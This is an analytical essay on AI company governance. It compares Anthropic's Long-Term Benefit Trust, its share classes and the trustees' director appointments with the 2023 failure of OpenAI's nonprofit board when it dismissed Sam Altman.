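# Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust judged against the failure of OpenAI's nonprofit board

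## How OpenAI and Anthropic limited their investors' control

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, lets the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) choose most of its board of directors. The Trust has up to five trustees, who are outsiders with no financial stake in the company. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and Anthropic's main competitor, had also given control to people its investors did not choose. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and five days later he was back in the job. Anthropic's leaders have said that their own arrangement makes such an episode much less likely.

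### What a board does and who elects it

A corporation's board of directors chooses the chief executive, oversees their work and can fire them. The chief executive hires the staff and runs the business. In an ordinary company, the stockholders, the people and funds that own its shares, elect the directors and can vote them out. Stockholders who dislike the chief executive cannot dismiss that person themselves, but they can vote for directors who will.

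Directors also have a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act with care and loyalty for someone else or for a stated purpose. A director could breach it by steering a contract to a relative's firm or by approving a merger without reading the terms. In an ordinary company, directors owe this duty to the corporation and its stockholders, and stockholders can sue over a breach. When Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023, it pointed out that only stockholders have the rights to elect, remove and sue directors, and that directors often receive part of their pay in shares. Lawyers disagree about how far directors may consider anyone else's interests. Anthropic argued that, whatever the answer, all the main incentives push directors to serve stockholders' financial interests.

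A company's certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with a state (Delaware, in Anthropic's case), can create several classes of shares. One class may carry both votes and a claim on the profits, while another carries only a claim on the profits. Founders who want to raise money and keep control often give themselves a class with extra votes. Anthropic also uses share classes to allocate votes, but it gives them to people who have no money in the company.

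### Why investors might not get the last word

Anthropic bases its case on externalities, the costs or benefits that a deal brings to people who took no part in it, such as a factory's pollution of a town downstream. Customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate terms with a company, but the general public has no contract through which to do so. Anthropic expects AI's externalities to be larger than any before, ranging from threats to national security and humanity itself to great gains in health. It argued in 2023 that laws and social norms had not caught up with the technology.

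The conflict arises in practice when a new model is nearly ready. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told Time magazine in 2024 that a company gains a clear economic advantage from any extra time it has the best model on the market. But the longer its safety researchers test the model before release, the more confident they can be that a launch is safe. Investors profit from an early release, while much of the harm from a dangerous one would fall on people who own no shares. Anthropic does not expect this conflict every day. It believes safety and commercial success mostly help each other, and it designed the Trust for extreme events.

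In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Harvard scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) find three beliefs behind arrangements of this sort: that a company should serve society as well as its owners, that directors whom investors appoint cannot be relied on to do so, and that people who answer to nobody, whom they call guardians, can stand in for society. They doubt the third belief, because a company can reward directors for profit but nobody knows how to reward them for benefiting humanity. The usual criticism is that guardians will do too little and give way to investors when money is short. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may do too much, harming both the investors and their own mission.

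Fried and Reiter know of only one company that limited investors' control this way before OpenAI and Anthropic did. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board controlled by independent directors, who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For about two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. In 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew the licence of the brand's Israeli producer. After years of lawsuits, boycotts and divestment, Unilever gave the producer everything it needed to keep selling there permanently, the opposite of what the directors wanted. Fried and Reiter count OpenAI's crisis as a second failure of the same kind. Two cases are limited evidence, and they acknowledge that AI, unlike ice cream, could pose a major threat to humanity. Still, a company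 that takes final control away from investors has to give it to someone else, who can also be wrong.

### OpenAI's structure in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation with no owners. Its certificate of incorporation ruled out capital stock and committed its property irrevocably to its charitable purposes. Because there were no stockholders to elect a board, the directors chose their own colleagues and successors. The bylaws in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's registry of charities, made the sitting directors the corporation's only members and gave the members the exclusive right to elect directors. The members could also remove any director at any time, with or without cause. Those bylaws allowed at most seven directors, and OpenAI listed eight in March 2019, so some of the text must have changed, but Fried and Reiter describe the 2023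 board as self-perpetuating too.

Gifts and grants did not bring in enough money for the computing power OpenAI wanted. OpenAI (2019) expected to need billions of dollars and announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed multiple of their stake. The multiple was 100 for the first round of investors, so someone who invested $10 million could get back at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds. Any return above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

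The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors and employees all signed agreements putting the OpenAI Charter, the organisation's statement of its mission and principles, ahead of their returns, even if they lost their entire stake. Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake at one time, and those who did could not vote on questions where the mission and the investors' interests might conflict, including payouts to investors.

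By 2023 OpenAI's structure had gained more layers. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024) traces it from the nonprofit through an intermediate company to the capped-profit partnership, and then to another company in which Microsoft was a minority owner. That last company's operating agreement advised investors to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, according to The Fletcher School at Tufts University, but got no seat on the nonprofit's board. Large venture capital firms such as Sequoia Capital also had no say in decisions, Fortune (2023) reported during the crisis.

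According to its Charter, OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that OpenAI also understood its board to be still a nonprofit's board, with each director required to perform the duties that go with that. Aprill and colleagues state more precisely that the directors owed their duty to the nonprofit, in light of its charitable purposes. The difference matters somewhat in practice, because humanity cannot go to court to enforce a duty owed to it, while state regulators oversee charities like the nonprofit. On either reading, the directors had no duty to earn investors a return.

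OpenAI's investors therefore had no votes on the board, which owed them no loyalty, yet Altman still returned. Time attributes this to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees who held valuable equity. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, which the Harvard Law Review published in 2025, asks whether AI companies have been "solving for the wrong variable" by weakening shareholders. These designs guard against lawsuits, activist campaigns and contested board elections, but they did not stop people from pressuring OpenAI's board in other ways.

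OpenAI replaced this arrangement in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit is now a foundation that appoints the board of a for-profit company, and the company's investors hold ordinary stock.

### Anthropic and the origin of the Trust

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders had worked at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had been OpenAI's vice president for research and had written most of its Charter, according to Time. They founded Anthropic in 2021 with much the same worry about commercial pressure, but unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has had stockholders from the start, some of whom vote.

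Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The PBC form legally allows directors to hold back a profitable product for safety reasons but does not require them to, and Israel calls it "a flexibility, not a mandate". By default, stockholders still elect the directors. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (October 2023), Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers who helped design the Trust, call the PBC form the company's first step and the Trust its main innovation.

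The trustees elect and can remove a majority of the directors, here called the Trust directors. The whole board chooses and oversees the chief executive, who runs the company with the other managers. The trustees do not sit on the board or manage anything, so any influence they have over the release of an AI model has to pass through the directors. Anthropic described the result as "a different kind of stockholder". The Trust's power grew in stages, and Anthropic noted when Vas Narasimhan joined the board that his appointment gave the Trust directors a majority.

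Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, and trading began on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) put the gross proceeds at about $119.5 billion, including a private sale to seven technology companies, such as Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Those seven bought non-voting shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the filing that US law requires before a public sale, describes five classes of share.

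| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | Investors, including the public | General stockholder matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| Class N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| Class T | The Trust | Election and removal of the Trust directors | None |
| Class F (the founders' share) | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | General stockholder matters, with 50.1% of the total vote | None |
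| Class E (employee shares) | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | None |

An investor who bought Class A shares in November therefore has a full claim on Anthropic's success but cannot vote for most of its directors. The investor can vote on the remaining seats, though the founders hold a majority of those votes.

Anthropic planned the Trust before OpenAI's crisis, so it could not have created the Trust in response. It announced the Trust in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and the documents for its Series A funding round in 2021 already provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee". Since the committee would not elect its first director until 2023, Anthropic had time to ask lawyers and scholars to look for flaws in the design, and its board spent a year searching for the first trustees.

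Anthropic's founders knew OpenAI's structure from the inside, and Time writes that the experience made them want to do things differently. In its announcement, Anthropic argued from externalities and did not mention OpenAI, so the evidence for a connection is Time's reporting and the founders' careers. Anthropic's design is fairly consistent with such a connection. OpenAI's directors elected the board themselves and had no duty to make money for investors. At Anthropic, voting stockholders kept the right to elect some of the directors, and every director, whoever elected them, owes duties to stockholders.

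### The claim that it could not happen at Anthropic

Around Thanksgiving 2023, during the turmoil at OpenAI, Anthropic's investors and clients kept asking Israel whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told all of them that it could not. Some months later, Amodei more cautiously told Time that Anthropic's "checks and balances" made it "much harder for something like that to happen". Amodei's claim is the one worth testing, because Israel's looks too strong on its face. Anthropic's board also chooses the chief executive, and a board that can appoint a chief executive can ordinarily dismiss one.

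Israel was confident partly because of the duties just described. If Trust directors owe stockholders the same loyalty as other directors do, they probably could not do anything as drastic as OpenAI's board did. Fried and Reiter point to a different safeguard, the stockholder override, which lets a large majority of stockholders change or end the Trust without the trustees' consent. They think this power may be why Anthropic has so far avoided what happened at OpenAI.

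The investors and clients who called Israel feared a board that might wreck the company, and Israel's answer reassures only them. Someone who wants a company with dangerous technology to be restrained could worry more that the OpenAI directors who acted were beaten within five days, and that most of them then left the board. Time concluded that Trust directors will in practice face incentives similar to those of the rest of the board, which limits the Trust's influence over the company. Whatever keeps these directors from endangering Anthropic is likely to make them a weaker check on it too.

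## What went wrong when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman

On the morning of Friday 17 November 2023, six people sat on the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI. Three worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent directors who held no equity in OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur.

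For at least a year, Sutskever had considered removing Altman, but he thought it impossible while most directors were friendly to Altman. Then the board shrank as several directors left in quick succession, for different reasons. Sutskever testified to this in an October 2025 deposition for a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder of OpenAI, had brought against Altman and the company. Excerpts are on the forum LessWrong as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*.

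*Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that on 16 November Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. The vote was four to none because Altman and Brockman took no part, but the six directors would have split three to three if Sutskever had sided with them.

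### The five days

At noon on Friday, the directors told Altman on a video call that he was dismissed. They did not include Brockman in the call. OpenAI (2023) then published the board's statement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and had lost its confidence. The board gave no example. It also announced that Brockman would no longer chair the board but would keep his job, and he resigned the same day. Three more people left within hours, including the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

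Microsoft, which held 49% of OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary, had a few minutes' warning. Fried and Reiter recount that it publicly reaffirmed its commitment to OpenAI and to Murati while privately pressing for Altman's return. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital and other investors also campaigned for his return. By Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers were preparing the paperwork for a new company that could hire Altman and anyone who followed him.

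OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would not survive without Altman. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, argued that the directors could not have a duty to let the company die. Sutskever remembers Toner replying that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but that this was not one of them.

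The directors also talked to Anthropic that weekend. Sutskever said there was a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, but he did not know which side had approached the other. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, another Anthropic co-founder, joined a call with the board. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal and found the other directors much more open to it, Toner most of all. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended.

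By Sunday evening D'Angelo was trying to get his colleagues to agree on a new board line-up, but Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had rejected it. Altman complained to Murati by text that the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". If so, they changed course that night, when they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that removing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and it offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff.

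On Monday 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Field puts the eventual number above 750, which would be about 97% of the staff. Murati signed first. Sutskever signed too and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. According to Piedmont Exedra, he later told the court that he had feared the company would be destroyed and that his reversal was "a Hail Mary" to save it.

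The directors gave in late on Tuesday 21 November, and the news came out the next day. Altman returned as chief executive but not, at first, as a director. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley, three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, left the board. D'Angelo, the fourth, stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Nadella has testified that he vetoed some candidates for the new board and approved others, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Taylor told the same court that, technically, the outgoing directors appointed the new ones.

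### Why the directors acted

The directors said they dismissed Altman mainly because they could not rely on what he told them. Toner described a "pattern of behavior", rather than a single cause, involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). McCauley testified to "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). For example, the board reportedly learned of ChatGPT's launch only afterwards.

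Much of the detail came from a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote because the independent directors had asked him for evidence. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He testified at trial that he had spent about a year gathering the material, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he believed Altman would shut down the discussions if he learned of them.

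Most of the memo's screenshots, perhaps all, came from Murati, and Sutskever checked very little. He named several colleagues as possible witnesses but did not speak to them, and he recalled no discussion with other directors about doing so. One charge concerned an internal safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. In 2025 Sutskever admitted that he had never known whether the model went through the review or whether Altman was for or against it. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

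Murati has since testified that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Futurism's *Under Oath* also reports her claim that he once wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. These first-hand accounts are stronger evidence than the memo, but the directors did not have them in sworn form when they voted.

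Altman denies the central accusation. He told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The Mendocino Voice reported that Musk's lawyer could by then list four former colleagues who had testified that Altman lied to or misled them: Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley.

The other main source is a review by the law firm WilmerHale, commissioned in December 2023 by two of the new directors, Taylor and Summers. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI released only a summary, in March 2024, on the day it announced that Altman would rejoin the board. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had described its reasons accurately in its public statement and had acted within its discretion in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not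 mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the old directors had acted in good faith, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

The accounts conflict most over whether safety concerns motivated the dismissal. WilmerHale found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Murati likewise called her own complaints "completely management related". But Sutskever wrote in his memo that Altman had created an environment unfit for developing safe AI. During the crisis, Murati also texted Altman that the directors did not want his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI OpenAI was trying to build). Fried and Reiter think safety was at least part of the motive.

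These positions are probably closer than they look, because a director who cannot believe the chief executive about whether a safety review took place has a problem of both trust and safety. Still, none of this evidence suggests that the board was trying to stop a particular dangerous product.

How the board handled the dismissal is less disputed. WilmerHale found that the directors, who had claimed "a deliberative review process", acted on a shortened timetable, gave important stakeholders no notice, made no full inquiry and gave Altman no chance to respond. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. The directors also badly misjudged how people would react. They thought removing Altman would ease the company's management problems, and Sutskever had not expected the staff "to feel strongly either way".

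No court has decided whose version is right. Musk claimed that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, but on 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

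The witnesses also had their own interests. Sutskever still held a financial stake in OpenAI when he testified and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. His admission that he checked so little embarrasses him but helps OpenAI. Taylor and Summers, who commissioned the review, owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back. The findings about process are the most reliable evidence, because WilmerHale and one of the directors who voted agree on them.

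### Five weaknesses

The board's membership was unstable. Only the directors could fill vacancies, and they had left the seats vacated in 2023 empty. With so few directors, one change of mind could reverse the board's direction, and Sutskever changed his within four days of the dismissal. Even before the crisis, directors had considered removing one another. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this close to "obviously inappropriate" and at one point told Altman that he would support her removal. The directors' power to fill their own seats did not protect them either, because under pressure they used it to hand the board to people whom their largest investor had vetted.

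The directors also depended on Altman for information. McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed. The independent directors had jobs elsewhere. Sutskever saw McCauley at the office about as often as the board met, and she and Toner did not attend every meeting in person. Once the directors doubted Altman, they had to rely on people who worked under him. They could not easily check what those people said, because every extra interview raised the chance that Altman would find out. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify on nonprofit governance, said a board should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive. That is sound advice, but a board can follow it only if it can tell when the information is incomplete or unreliable.

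The board's failure to explain its decision made the crisis harder to manage. Nadella said he could not get a straight answer from the directors and called the episode "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Even Shear, whom the board had just hired, threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Employees heard from other people instead. Executive Brad Lightcap wrote to staff about their "confusion, sadness, and perhaps some fear", as Fortune (2023) reported, and McCauley heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them of "an evil coup".

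The board had not prepared any allies who might have answered. Murati was the obvious one, since her complaints had helped to start the process. She told the directors that she would stay on as interim chief executive only if they could "legitimize" their decision. Toner thought Murati was the person who could have done that, by telling her team what she had told the board. In Toner's words, Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". The board made a serious mistake when it made Murati the public face of the decision before finding out whether she would defend it.

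The directors had the legal authority to fire Altman but lacked practical leverage, because they could not make the staff stay and most of what OpenAI needed to operate came from Microsoft. By then Microsoft had made three investments in OpenAI, the largest of them $10 billion in 2023, and had built supercomputers for it. Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology, though OpenAI could sell the technology too. It could place 20 of its employees inside OpenAI and had a say in major decisions that affected the technology's commercial use. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter of the Harvard Law Review's 2025 survey of AI law, Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

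Microsoft already had the technology, the computers and the money, and its job offer to OpenAI's employees was a way to get the people as well. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" for the directors because it made the employees' threat to leave much more believable. Nadella said that the employees were already planning to leave and that he wanted to keep rivals from hiring them. Both accounts could be true, and in either case the board was about to be left in control of a company with almost no employees.

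Employees also had money at stake. Outside investors were pulling out of deals that would have let staff sell their shares, and some were considering valuing the shares at zero. Thrive Capital did buy shares from employees in February 2024, at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. That does not prove that people signed for money, since many may have been loyal to Altman or angry about an unexplained decision, and Sutskever said he was not worried about his own equity.

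Finally, investors had no lawful way to object from within the company, because OpenAI's structure gave them neither the vote nor the claim to directors' loyalty that ordinary stockholders have. Kwon accused the directors of violating their fiduciary duties, but his argument could succeed only if the nonprofit's mission required the company to survive. Investors could only apply pressure outside the company's rules, through private lobbying and, in Microsoft's case, an offer to hire the entire staff, and these methods could have destroyed the company.

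### Too much power, too little, or poor handling

Fried and Reiter think the board did too much. They mainly blame the directors' freedom from investors, which covers both the board's choosing its own members and the lack of a channel for objections. They doubt the crisis would have happened if the directors had answered to people with money at risk. They also argue that the dismissal backfired. Altman stayed, while Sutskever, Murati and most of the directors left. In an interview with Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, Fried said the directors were not necessarily bad people but had "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it".

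There is some evidence for this. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. OpenAI also disbanded its Superalignment Team, which studied how to keep very powerful AI under control, shortly after Sutskever left in May 2024. But Sutskever said he left to pursue a new research vision that he thought suited a new company, and nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if the board had never acted. The charge that the directors nearly wiped out the investors also needs qualifying, because the directors dismissed only one executive. The staff then threatened to leave en masse, with the help of OpenAI's largest investor.

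*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the board had too little real power. The chapter focuses on "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own a share of the future profits and also provide something the company cannot replace. OpenAI had given equity to its staff and to Microsoft, who could do it far more damage by leaving than ordinary shareholders could. This suggests that giving investors a proper vote would solve little, since staff and Microsoft had the most power over OpenAI and did not need a vote to use it.

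The chapter is openly speculative about what happened inside OpenAI, but later testimony fits it well, especially Toner's account of the job offer and Nadella's account of choosing directors. Toner and McCauley reached a similar view in a 2024 Economist article, which Time quoted. They wrote that self-regulation by AI companies would be unenforceable under the pressure of profit, and that governments had to play an active role. However, as former directors, they have a reason to blame the structure for a defeat they partly caused.

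The structure may also have been sound, and the directors may have used it badly. People who hold this view stress that the board failed to explain its decision and based it on poor information. OpenAI's first response reflected this view. In March 2024 it left the nonprofit in control, elected three more directors with experience of large organisations, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which gives employees a way to reach the board without going through the chief executive. Nadella, too, thought the board needed maturity more than expertise in safety, and he had mostly proposed general business leaders for it.

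Much of this conclusion is right, though it was convenient for those who had won. The directors could have interviewed the people named in the memo, given at least one example in their statement and made sure Murati supported them before they appointed her. But some of their mistakes had structural causes. They told few people about their plans because they feared Altman would stop them, and a board with its own sources of information would have had less need for secrecy. Better preparation might also have won over some of the staff, which would have weakened Microsoft's offer, but it would not have given the directors another supplier of computing power.

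## How the Trust elects directors and whom it has chosen

OpenAI's directors elected one another, so anyone who could put enough pressure on four people could change who controlled the company. At Anthropic, trustees who do not sit on the board choose most of the directors, and the directors do not decide who fills the Trust's seats. This separation protects the company only if the trustees use their power, which they have been slow to do.

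### The Class T share

The Trust's power over the board comes from a single share of Class T stock, whose holder can elect and remove a set number of directors. Anthropic created the class when it closed its Series C funding round in May 2023, and issued it only to the Trust. The Trust used to hold 1,000 of these shares, but Anthropic merged them into one in September 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous loops (2026). The merger did not change the Trust's votes, because the Trust held the whole class before and after it.

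The right to remove directors matters as much as the right to elect them. Without it, a director could stop acting as the trustees expected and still keep the seat until the next election. Anthropic expected in 2023 that most directors would eventually feel accountable to the Trust as well as to stockholders, and so would weigh the public benefit more seriously. The trustees cannot tell a director how to vote, but they can choose someone whose judgement they trust and replace that person if they chose wrongly.

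The Class T share also gives the Trust a right to advance notice of certain steps that could greatly change Anthropic. As examples, loops lists the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. In 2024 the blog AI Lab Watch obtained the certificate of incorporation then in force and described it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Under that version, the Trust had five calendar days to intervene before Anthropic sold or transferred stock with half or more of the votes. The right to notice does not let the Trust veto a sale, so to stop one, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them within those five days.

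The certificate implies that the Trust is a party to another contract, a Voting Agreement, which could oblige it to appoint directors in certain ways. The agreement was not public when loops wrote in October 2026. There is no evidence that it limits the trustees' choice, but only its text could rule that out.

### From one seat to a majority

Anthropic gave the Trust the power to elect directors in stages. In early 2024 the Trust could elect one of five directors. It gained a second seat in July 2024 and a third in November 2024, which gave it the right to elect a majority. Time reported this schedule in advance, based on Israel's account and a copy of the certificate. The stages depended on dates and on how much money Anthropic had raised, so slow fundraising could delay but not prevent the Trust's majority.

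According to the wording in the discussion of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the last step would come on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total, whichever was earlier. The step came in November 2024, so the board must have made that determination around March of that year. Anthropic's rapid fundraising, mostly from Amazon and Google, therefore brought the Trust's majority forward by about two and a half years.

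Anthropic gave two reasons for the delay. The Trust was an experiment, and starting slowly would leave time to correct mistakes. Anthropic also supposed that a young company often works best with simple governance and few people to consult, while a mature company affects society more and needs stronger checks.

A fundraising trigger fits the argument about maturity fairly well, because a company that has raised $6 billion is no longer small and has more investors whose money could influence its decisions. The trigger does much less to help Anthropic learn from the experiment. By November 2024 the trustees had elected one director, who had served for about six months, so Anthropic had almost no experience to base corrections on.

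The wording also gave the existing board some influence over the timing, because the eight months began only when the directors determined that the company had reached $6 billion. The Trust had not elected any directors at that point. The board does not seem to have delayed, since by May 2024 Israel had told Time that Anthropic had passed the fundraising milestones.

The board later grew to seven directors, and the number chosen by the trustees grew to four. Before the stock listing, holders of common stock elected two of the other directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with voting preferred stock elected the third, Yasmin Razavi. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that since the listing, the founders' share has carried a majority of the votes for all three seats. The co-founders can therefore decide who fills them.

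Four out of seven directors is a majority of one, as three out of five was. Under earlier versions of the certificate, certain matters, which Anthropic listed in a private agreement, needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the director elected by the preferred stockholders. Three out of five is 60% and four out of seven is about 57%, so on a full board the Trust directors could not have approved those matters alone, even if they all agreed. The certificate no longer contained this rule by September 2026, but loops thinks that another private agreement probably still gives the preferred stockholders' director some powers.

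Because the Trust controls most of the board seats, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need an independent committee to nominate directors and oversee governance. Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on its nominating and governance committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report on the S-1. The exemption makes sense for a company whose owner wants to run it, but at Anthropic the power of an independent body allows an executive to take a committee seat that would otherwise go to an independent director.

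### Whom the Trust has chosen

The trustees had elected four directors by April 2026, counting Liddell, who was probably their choice. The table compares the seats the Trust could fill with the directors it had in office.

| Date | What happened | Seats the Trust could fill | Trust directors in office |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | The Trust elects Jay Kreps, co-founder and chief executive of the data company Confluent | 1 of 5 | 1 |
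| July 2024 | The Trust gains a second seat | 2 of 5 | 1 |
| November 2024 | The Trust gains a third seat | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| 2025 | The Trust elects Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | A majority | 2 |
| 13 February 2026 | Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, joins the board | A majority | 3 of 6 directors |
| 14 April 2026 | The Trust elects Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 directors |
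| 22 May 2026 | Kreps resigns | 4 of 7 | 3 of 6 directors |
| 7 October 2026 | Kreps's seat is still vacant | 4 of 7 | 3 of 6 directors |

The Trust gained the right to elect a majority of directors in November 2024 but did not have a majority until 14 April 2026, about 17 months later. It kept that majority for 38 days and had not regained it by 7 October 2026, although it had the right to one throughout.

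Anthropic promised in 2023 that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, and the trustees did so 13 months before the certificate's final deadline of May 2027. Anthropic was not withholding the promised seats. The trustees already had the right to fill them, so the timing was their responsibility. But if Anthropic needed a stronger check by November 2024, as its own schedule implied, the trustees were slow to provide it.

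Nobody has publicly explained the delay. It may be partly because people with enough experience and no conflict of interest are hard to find, especially as AI spreads into more industries. loops presumes that Kreps, who ran a software company, left because of such a conflict. If so, the trustees should expect more sudden departures among directors who run companies and have replacements in mind.

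The count in the table depends on who appointed Liddell. Anthropic credited the Trust when it announced Kreps and Hastings, but when it announced Liddell, it did not say who had chosen him. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that "Trust-appointed directors now make up a majority of the Board", which on a board of seven requires at least four. Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan account for three. By elimination, loops concludes that Liddell was the fourth. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics who has followed the Trust on an online forum, first thought so too, but later decided that Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei.

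Liddell is more likely than Daniela Amodei to have held a Trust seat. According to loops's reading of the certificate, both Amodeis held seats that belonged to common stockholders. If Daniela Amodei had held a Trust seat, the Trust would probably have had three of the five directors as soon as Hastings joined in 2025, and Anthropic would have had little reason to announce a new majority in April 2026.

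A majority that depended on Daniela Amodei's vote would hardly be independent of management, because she co-founded the company and runs it with her brother. The announcement about Liddell could have clarified in one more sentence whether the majority depends on her.

### The vacant seat and the chief executive's extra vote

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Trust directors as a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, a term that includes vacant seats. When one Trust seat was vacant, the Trust still had the right to a majority, but its three directors were only half of the six serving.

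A tied vote normally defeats a proposal, so three directors out of six can at least block what they oppose. But when loops examined Anthropic's certificate in October 2026, it allowed the chief executive to break a tie, as long as he was also a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. Dario Amodei is both chief executive and a director, so he would in effect have a second vote in a tie.

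A single vacancy among the Trust directors takes away their power to block a decision as well as their power to make one. Suppose Amodei wants to release a model before the safety researchers finish their tests, and the board votes on it. The Trust directors all vote against the release, and the other three directors vote for it. With a full board, the Trust directors win four to three. With one Trust seat vacant, the vote is tied three to three, and Amodei can break the tie to approve the release. If the Trust directors instead propose a delay, he can break the tie to defeat it.

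The two groups might not vote this way. Razavi might side with the Trust directors, or one of them might agree with Amodei. The exception for conflicts of interest would presumably also stop Amodei from breaking a tie about his own dismissal. But the Trust exists for the rare cases in which directors disagree about something serious, and the tie-break matters most then.

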